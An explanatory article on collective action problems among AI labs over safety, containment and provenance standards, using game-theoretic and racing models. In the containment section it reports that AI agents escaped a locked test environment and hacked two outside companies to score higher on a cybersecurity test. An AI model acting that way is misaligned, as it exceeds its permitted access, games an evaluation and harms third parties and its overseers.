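# Collective action among AI developers and data producers on safety and provenance standards

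## What is the collective action problem over AI safety and provenance standards?

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain if all of them cooperated, but individual incentives or doubts about the others discourage them from doing so. In a common example, each factory saves money by dumping its waste into a river, but all of them then draw dirty water. In artificial intelligence (AI), cooperating means following a shared standard, a rule of conduct for several rivals that may be based on a promise, a contract or a law. The disputed rules cover how carefully companies test their models, how securely they store them, how fast they build them, and what records they keep of the data that goes in and the content that comes out.

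The central companies are the frontier developers, or labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train on the work of data producers: publishers, artists, online platforms, dataset makers, and the many people who have posted something in public. Dataset vendors collect, clean and resell part of that material. Cloud and chip firms supply the computing power, and they sell more of it when the labs build faster. Customers, from governments to individual chatbot users, mostly cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one.

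### Three kinds of standard, and who pays for them

Safety standards govern the tests a lab runs before release, the capability thresholds at which it must add safeguards or stop, and the pace of development. The lab pays for the staff and computing time needed to meet them. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a careful lab may also lose the advantage of being first to market or have to give up lucrative products, such as a facial recognition system that would undermine civil liberties. The lab gets some of the benefit through a better reputation and fewer lawsuits, but much of it goes to people who never bought anything from the lab. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it. Similarly, faulty brakes endanger both drivers and pedestrians,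 but a carmaker has less reason to spend money protecting the pedestrians because they aren't its customers.

Containment means keeping a model, its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its actions inside the limits its developer has set. This also requires the lab to employ security staff and accept slower research, but the lab has a stronger private motive here, because a rival that steals the weights also takes the lead they represent. The rest of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The two were Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and Modal Labs, a cloud provider. OpenAI paused its own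 training afterwards, so it bore some of the consequences, but neither of the other firms had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Provenance is a record of where data or content came from, under what permission, and whether AI produced it. A lab can keep such a record of its training data, and it can attach a content mark (a watermark or signed metadata) to what its models produce. The mismatch between who bears the burden and who benefits is greatest for training data. Good records take work to keep, may oblige the lab to buy licences, and give evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Data producers benefit because they can see what the lab used and ask for money. Adding a content mark takes some engineering and may lose the developer some customers who would rather pass the output off as their own. Readers and platforms benefit, and so do other developers, who want to keep AI output out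 of their training data for fear of "model collapse", the deterioration of models that learn from it.

Competition can benefit the public even when it creates a collective action problem for the competitors, as a price war does for sellers. It also doesn't always make products less safe. Drug companies want to reach the market early, but they don't compete by selling untested pills. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. They judged that AI companies faced weaker pressures of this kind, partly because nobody, including the developers, could reliably measure how risky a given system was.

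### An example with two labs

Suppose that labs A and B sell similar models, and each must decide whether to adopt a common standard for testing before release. Their payoffs include profit and whatever else their owners care about. If both adopt the standard, each gets 3. If only one adopts it, that lab loses customers to its faster rival and gets 0, while the rival gets 4. If neither adopts it, each gets 1, because they compete on the same equal terms as if both had adopted it, but their products are riskier. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

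| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not adopt** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 by not adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by not adopting. Not adopting is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that does best whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so neither adopts and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both adopted. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after the story of two suspects who each do better by informing on the other.

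The lab that takes the 4 is free-riding: it benefits from its rival's compliance without bearing the cost of complying itself. That benefit is a public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and that one party's use leaves no less for others. For example, lab A's tests help earn public trust in AI products, and that trust can help lab B sell its own.

Suppose that outsiders usually notice when a lab skips tests that its rival runs, and that the resulting loss of customers cuts the payoff from defecting against an adopter from 4 to 2. Each lab then does better by adopting if its rival adopts, getting 3 instead of 2, so adoption by both becomes a Nash equilibrium. Adoption by neither remains an equilibrium, because a lab that expects its rival not to adopt still gets 1 by not adopting and 0 by adopting alone. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma,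 in which each player wants to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they do not.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will adopt. In the assurance game, A's average payoff is 3*p* from adopting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from holding back, so adopting is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from adopting. Enough reassurance about B therefore makes adopting A's better choice in the assurance game, but no amount does so in the prisoner's dilemma.

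The phrase "collective action problem" covers both games. Askell and colleagues deliberately defined it that way. They took an older definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which each party does better by defecting regardless of what others do, and replaced that condition with "given what we expect others will do". Discussions of remedies can easily overlook the difference between the games. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, holds that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. That is right for a single round of the first game but too strong for the second, where a promise can hold if each lab can see that the other is keeping it.

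### Why the standards differ in structure

The two-lab example fits safety testing best, because testing takes time and labs compete on time. Askell and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" in which one company cuts its spending on safety to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens the others', so they cut their own spending to catch up. The argument depends on there being an advantage to coming first, and the researchers concede that there may be none. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and enter a market the leader has already explored, and some economists think latecomers often do better. If so, a lab loses little by testing, and the dilemma is weaker.

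Containment works differently, since one lab's failure can harm everyone, however careful the others have been. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good need not add up. The smallest contribution to a weakest-link good sets the amount everybody gets. For example, if each household on an island maintains its own stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods. A published method for testing models is closer to a best-shot good, where the largest contribution sets the amount, because one good method can serve every lab.

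Free-riding on a weakest-link good is hard, because a contributor who gives less lowers the total for itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Labs are in a less favourable position than the subjects, who moved in turn, so that the second knew what the first had given. A lab knows little about its rivals' security. It also gains time on them if it skimps on containment, which brings back some of the prisoner's dilemma.

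Another drawback of a weakest-link standard is that one participant can undo it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of an idealistic founder who does not mind running at a loss, believes the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values is solved, and releases a dangerous system in good faith. This founder is not free-riding, and changing the payoffs would do little to stop the release. Some lapses are also permanent. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no practical way to roll back access if a fault is discovered.

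A content mark is a network good, meaning that it becomes more valuable as more firms use it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all pictures online come from AI, and that ten firms produce equal shares of them. If one firm marks its pictures, an unmarked picture still has a 47 percent chance of being AI-made, so a viewer can infer almost nothing from the missing mark. If nine firms mark theirs, the chance falls to 9 percent. The first firm to adopt pays the full cost of marking for very little effect, so each firm has a reason to wait until enough others have started. This resembles the assurance game, but the firms must also agree on a format that the same software can read.

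Records of training data may not pose a collective action problem for the labs. If every lab would rather that no lab had to document its sources and pay for licences, then joint neglect is the outcome they like best. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Askell and colleagues similarly say that competition with harmful side effects creates a collective action problem for the competing producers only if the outcome is also bad for them. Otherwise the harm is an externality, and better coordination among labs would not fix it. Data producers do have a collective action problem of their own, since each might gain if all of them withheld their work until a lab paid, but a single refusal barely affects the lab.

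### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues use a payoff table like the one above to derive five factors that raise a company's incentive to cooperate. One concerns what the company believes about its rival, and the other four each concern one of the four payoffs.

| Factor | In the two-lab example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab thinks it more likely that the other will adopt | A lab publishes enough about its tests for a rival to check them |
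| Shared upside | The 3 for joint adoption rises | Customers pay more for AI systems that meet the standard |
| Low exposure | The 0 for adopting alone rises | A lab that releases six months late keeps most of its customers |
| Low advantage | The 4 for defecting against an adopter falls | A regulator fines a lab that skips the tests |
| Shared downside | The 1 for joint neglect falls | One accident would turn the public against every lab |

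In the assurance version of the example, where defecting against an adopter has a payoff of 2, a lab had to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would adopt. Raising the payoff for joint adoption from 3 to 4 lowers that threshold to one third. Lowering the payoff for defecting against an adopter from 2 to 1 has the same effect, as does raising the payoff for adopting alone from 0 to one half or lowering the payoff for joint defection from 1 to one half. These changes can therefore partly substitute for one another, and a standard that cannot offer labs much reward may still succeed if a lab loses little by adopting it alone.

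One circumstance often affects several factors. When two labs are nearly level, each gains more by defecting and knows that the other does too, so they trust each other less. Differing views of the risk have a similar effect, because a lab that thinks the danger is slight sees little harm in defecting, and more cautious labs, knowing this, expect it to defect. Labs can also try to change these conditions. In 2018 OpenAI, citing worries about a race, pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it instead. A leading lab that believed this pledge would have less to lose by being careful.

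Shared downside needs more care than the other factors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could make the public distrust the whole industry, so measures to prevent one might raise the labs' own profits. But suppose the payoff for joint neglect in the original table were −1 instead of 1. A lab that expects its rival not to adopt would then do better by adopting alone, for 0. The game becomes chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, and the likely result is that one lab tests while the other free-rides. More trust then makes matters worse, because the surer A is that B will adopt, the more A expects to gain by not adopting. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind when they say that trust helps.

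### Which game the labs are in

Axios calls the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. A lab would be right to fear acting alone in either version of the two-lab example, since a lone adopter gets 0 in both, so this pressure isn't evidence that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. The two versions differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals were complying, which is an empirical question about payoffs and beliefs.

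*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that can each develop the technology at a baseline or accelerated speed. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country at baseline speed beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than one half, and acceleration by either country imposes a loss of *c* on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left side is the increase in a country's expected winnings if it accelerates and its rival does not. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, this increase is 2. Both countries then accelerate whatever the other does if *c* is below 2. If *c* is above 2, mutual caution is also an equilibrium.

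The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds a similar crossover by weighing the probability of catastrophe against the value of winning. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into an assurance game if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the chance must reach 50 percent if the two are equal in size. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs argument by argument until it becomes an assurance game. They say that only the order of their payoffs should be taken seriously, and that order depends on their judgement of the risks, which a more optimistic lab would dispute.

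Most of this work is about states, but a company has a reason to set *c* lower than a state would. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to disasters whose cost exceeds its ability to pay, as Askell and colleagues observe. This pushes labs towards the prisoner's dilemma even where their governments would be in an assurance game.

Other game structures are possible. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so a single round is a deadlock. Over the whole race, two consistently safe players can expect 59 each, while two consistently unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Playing safe is therefore better for both only when the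 risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent, and below that level they face no dilemma.

Rivals may also be in different positions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states of unequal strength. Under some conditions the states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and under others both prefer to pause whatever the other does. In a further case, which the paper calls subversion, the leader would pause even if its rival did not, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard keeps going because it sees its one chance to overtake.

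## When does competition lead developers to cut safety?

In the two-lab example, each lab either adopted a testing standard or didn't. Real labs choose how much care to take, and their choice may depend on how far ahead they are and what they know about their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice that later researchers have extended.

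### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

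Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, *e* is 0.5, and both teams know these numbers. B can let A win, which gives B a payoff of half A's safety level. Or B can take fewer precautions and overtake A, but it starts 0.3 behind, so its safety level must be more than 0.3 below A's. If A chose total safety, B would get 0.5 by letting A win and almost 0.7 by overtaking, so it would overtake. A would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and B would cut again. The cuts end when A's safety level is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Both teams then score 0.3, and the stronger team wins the tie. B gets 0.3 by letting A win and would get slightly less by overtaking, so it stops cutting. A wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster, and it can't add precautions without losing to B.

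In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80 percent. If the lead stayed at 0.3 and *e* fell to 0.3, A could take every precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses one proposal for lowering *e* through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits.

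Both teams would be better off if they agreed to total safety, since A would get 1 instead of 0.6 and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. Only B has a reason to break the agreement, because A would win anyway. The pressure to cut safety therefore starts with the team that is behind, even though the leader's AI is the one that may cause the disaster.

### More teams and more information

The table applies the model's formulas to races in which chance decides who is ahead, with *e* at 0.5. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. A higher μ makes the race depend more on capability, so a team gains less by skimping on safety. Dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but for only a sixth of the largest possible gap when μ is 6.

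| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When every team's capability is public, extra teams always raise the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. With μ at 1, the average gap between them is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then cut safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

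Risk is lowest when teams don't even know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners. Whether it is worse for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on μ. When μ is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close, which happens much more often. But when μ is 1, weak teams are common, and public knowledge is safer because a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to be careful.

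In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams were close to the first row of the table, since nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Today's labs can try out each other's released models, so they are nearer the last row. But these results concern knowledge of how far along rivals are, while cooperation in an assurance game depends on knowing whether rivals are complying. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice, and the researchers concede that secrecy about capabilities could make agreements harder to reach.

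The model also leaves out luck, because the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In this version, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.3 wins 65 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. When *m* is low, dropping precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the state has less reason to drop them. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

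Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. States that know they are evenly matched cut corners if a small lead decides the race, but they quickly become careful as luck grows more important. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. If this applies to labs, openness about progress is most useful early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and most dangerous near the end.

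Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. The researchers attribute the build-up to private information and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. The case fits only loosely, because the US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and in the model a state that is sure it is far behind should race less. The launch of Sputnik fits better, because it showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower then gave the American satellite programme a higher priority.

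One extension of the model is closer to the labs' situation. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers run risky tests and release products before anyone has won. When the loser's precautions matter too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take less care.

### A more fragmented industry

In these models, each team's capability is fixed and takes no resources to maintain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of "doom" if it gets there. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that doom hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

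Their main result is that fragmentation makes the race faster and more dangerous. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in a release from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology that might cause it.

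Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the same critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but if there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that share the risk of catastrophe, and adding labs likewise strengthens each lab's incentive to race. But Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each additional one makes the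 players less reckless. Whether a merger between labs would reduce the risk therefore depends on how the danger arises, not just on the number of labs.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the racing models, any resources or effort devoted to safety slow a developer down. This is realistic for testing before release, but other safety work improves the product. For example, preventing a coding assistant from deleting its user's files makes it both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that safety spending is difficult to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend plenty on preventing many types of accident. The same paper argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to understand catastrophic risks. That research costs money now, and a customer choosing between two chatbots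 would hardly notice if it were missing. The trade-off in the models therefore describes preparation for rare disasters better than it describes everyday reliability.

### Do winners take all?

Developers have little reason to cut safety when they would gain little by coming first. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a next-generation fighter jet, which even bitter rivals are unlikely to build recklessly because they would lose little by coming second. Several AI labs already sell competing models, so coming first has not yet given any of them the whole market.

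In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied a milder advantage, in which the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. Neither knows whether its technology is safe. Releasing early reveals whether it is, and the firm can withdraw the product if it isn't. If private tests are perfectly reliable and an early release loses money on average, the firms would jointly earn most by waiting, but each may still release early to take customers from the other.

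Competition can also make firms too slow. If private tests are poor and the firms use similar technology, each can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so each has a reason to let its rival go first and take the risk. For a given first-mover advantage, the model predicts a race to the bottom when the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, too few early releases when the danger is higher, and no early releases when it is so high that no firm wants to go first. The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product prevents any further harm, which would not be true of an AI model whose weights were already public.

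The size of the first-mover advantage is therefore crucial. Choi and colleagues name several sources: user data that improves the next model, the trouble of switching providers, and a lab's use of its own best models to do research. The last is growing in importance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. If a small lead today becomes a large one next year, the real race is becoming more like the one in the winner-takes-all models.

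Gan tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest for the lead and how much from each lab bearing only part of the harm. In the main example, three labs race at a speed that carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between this race and development under a common rule. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates because they depend on assumed inputs, including the share of computing power that racing labs devote to research.

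In Gan's model, the race would disappear if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because nobody could get ahead. Public information is dangerous in the earlier models, where a team learns that its rival is close but doesn't receive the rival's discoveries. Real labs publish late and keep much of their work private, so they are far from meeting Gan's condition.

### Do firms ignore harm to outsiders?

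The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take risks even though they suffer fully from a disaster. A race to the bottom therefore doesn't require indifference to outsiders, but such indifference makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is a system that can create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and they may not be the company's customers.

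Firms do bear some of the harm their products cause their own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, so it will pay more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it faces no legal liability.

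The incentive is incomplete because the provider bargains over its fee with each agency and receives only part of the value of a safer model. The agencies face a collective action problem: they might all gain by jointly paying for more safety, but separate negotiations don't produce that result. Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It shows how customers could reward reliability but doesn't measure how much they actually pay for it.

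Making firms pay for all the harm they cause would not necessarily produce the right amount of caution, because they don't receive all the benefits. In the single-firm version of the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm has the right incentive to release if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. For instance, if consumers gain twice as much from a product as the firm earns, the firm should be liable for a third of the harm. Full liability would make it wait too long. Even with this liability rule, competition can still cause a premature release, because releasing early also takes business from the other firm.

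### The race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", or a race to the top. If a careful company also succeeds commercially, its rivals have a reason to copy its precautions. In the two-lab example, this would raise the payoff for adopting a standard and lower the payoff for neglecting it.

The best evidence for this theory is the spread of written safety frameworks, which describe how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks also became a basis for regulation. Other companies did imitate Anthropic, but this doesn't show that customers were the reason, and publishing a framework is much easier than following it when a release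 is at stake.

Evidence from consumers is thinner. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. This suggests that a principled stand can attract users, but a few days of downloads after a public quarrel are weak evidence of whether people would choose a model because its developer had tested it for longer.

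Imitation may also be slow. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. It accepts that when one company fixes a fault that users dislike, its competitors face pressure to do the same. But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough, and for a weakest-link standard such as containment, one laggard can cause a disaster.

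Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this included a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), citing "a collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

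The race between teams A and B shows when that argument holds. If A chose total safety while B stayed at 0.3, B would win and the risk would rise from 40 to 70 percent. But if B saw A's choice before making its own, it could win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the risk would fall to just over 30 percent. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors similarly find that a firm's convincing commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down. Restraint by one lab can therefore reduce risk if rivals believe in it and respond by taking more care themselves.

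By September 2026, Amodei still wanted a race to the top but no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. He called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but that common limits on the speed of development would require coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support.

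## How do players behave in a repeated race, in theory and in experiments?

In most of the models above, a developer chooses how careful to be only once. Real labs choose again with every release, after seeing some of what their rivals did last time, so they can match a rival's caution or its shortcuts. Researchers have studied repeated races with simulated firms, paid volunteers and language models.

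### Firms that imitate success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds. In each round, a firm develops its AI either safely or unsafely. Safe development costs *c* and moves the firm forward one step. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Two rivals divide a market worth *b* in every round, in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete *W* steps wins a prize of *B*. An unsafe firm risks being found out, which would lose it that round's market revenue, and also risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has gained. The chance of disaster is *r* if the firm is unsafe in every round, and half that if it is unsafe in half of them.

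In a typical short race, *s* is 1.5, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so the market, at 4 per round, hardly matters. Two safe firms tie and get 50 each per round. Two unsafe firms also tie, but they finish in two thirds the time, so they average 75 each before allowing for disaster. An unsafe firm with a safe rival takes the whole prize and averages 150, while its rival gets almost nothing. The table multiplies the unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster and ignores market revenue.

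| Risk of disaster (*r*) | Each firm, both safe | Each firm, both unsafe | Unsafe firm with a safe rival | Type of game | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Assurance game | Safe |

The last column depends on how firms learn. Han and colleagues simulate 100 firms that tend to copy more successful firms rather than calculate their best choice. At each step, one firm compares its average payoff with that of another firm picked at random, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. In the main simulations, it switches 73 percent of the time if the other firm earns 10 more and 95 percent if the other earns 30 more. Occasionally, a firm tries a strategy at random. A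 firm can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's previous move.

Under this rule, the strategy that earns more when half the firms use each tends to take over. When the risk is 70 percent, a safe firm in such a mixed population earns an average of 25 and an unsafe firm almost 34, so unsafe development spreads, even though two safe firms would have no reason to change. An assurance game can therefore end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma if firms learn by copying whoever is doing well.

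Safe development is better for both firms when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the "dilemma zone", because firms end up developing unsafely even though it leaves them worse off. The range below 33 percent is the "innovation zone", where unsafe development is the better outcome and a rule against it would do harm. With five firms instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because one unsafe firm can beat all the safe ones.

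"Better" here refers only to the firms' average payoff. The model leaves out customers and bystanders, so a gamble in the innovation zone could still be bad for the public. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms the safe rival too. This changed almost nothing in short races, because a safe firm that is losing to an unsafe one has little left to lose. Getting caught also matters little in short races, because the unsafe firm loses one round's revenue but can still win the prize. Later versions of the model add separate rewards and punishments.

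Long races work differently because the prize adds little to each round's payoff. If the prize is a million steps away, it is worth almost nothing per round, and firms earn nearly all their income from the market. Suppose that safety costs 1 per round and nobody detects unsafe firms. Two safe firms then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe firms earn 2 each before allowing for disaster, so unsafe development earns more on average if the risk of disaster is below 50 percent. But the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival becomes dominant whenever the risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, firms therefore develop safely even though they would earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

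That conclusion depends on the assumption that a firm copying an unsafe rival bears no risk of disaster itself, even though it behaves unsafely in almost every round. In the version where a disaster hits both firms in full, the copying strategy takes over only above 50 percent, and the excess caution disappears. The case for loosening rules in a long race is therefore much weaker than the case for tightening them in a short one.

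### Unequal networks of firms

In the original model, any firm may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, gave each simulated firm a fixed set of competitors. The results barely changed when firms were placed on a grid, where each competed with four or eight neighbours. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many competitors and most firms have few, unsafe development became much rarer in the dilemma zone, though it didn't vanish.

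A likely reason is that other firms copy the hubs. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour but only 30 from each neighbour that has copied it, while a safe hub earns 50 from each neighbour that has copied it. The benefit disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided every firm's payoff by its number of competitors, so the benefit depends on hubs earning far more in total than other firms.

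The researchers also forced some of the best-connected firms, or hubs, to be safe whatever their rivals did. In short races this made many other firms safe as well, and converting a hub had more effect than converting a less connected firm. In long races, converting the single largest hub, one firm in a thousand, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the firms would have earned more by taking risks.

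This suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by focusing on a few central companies. But the frontier labs nearly all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population, in which this kind of inequality does not help. The network result fits the wider technology industry better, because a few large companies there compete in many markets while small ones compete in only one or two.

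### Adopting a shared norm

Firms in these races compete for a prize, but a safety norm can also depend on getting enough people to join in. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) modeled this problem with a similar imitation rule in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. They wanted to explain why ethical guidelines for AI had so little effect, even though one survey had found 84 such documents. In their model, researchers work in groups, and each decides whether to follow a norm at some cost. The whole group is safe if enough members follow it. Otherwise, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have, including those who complied.

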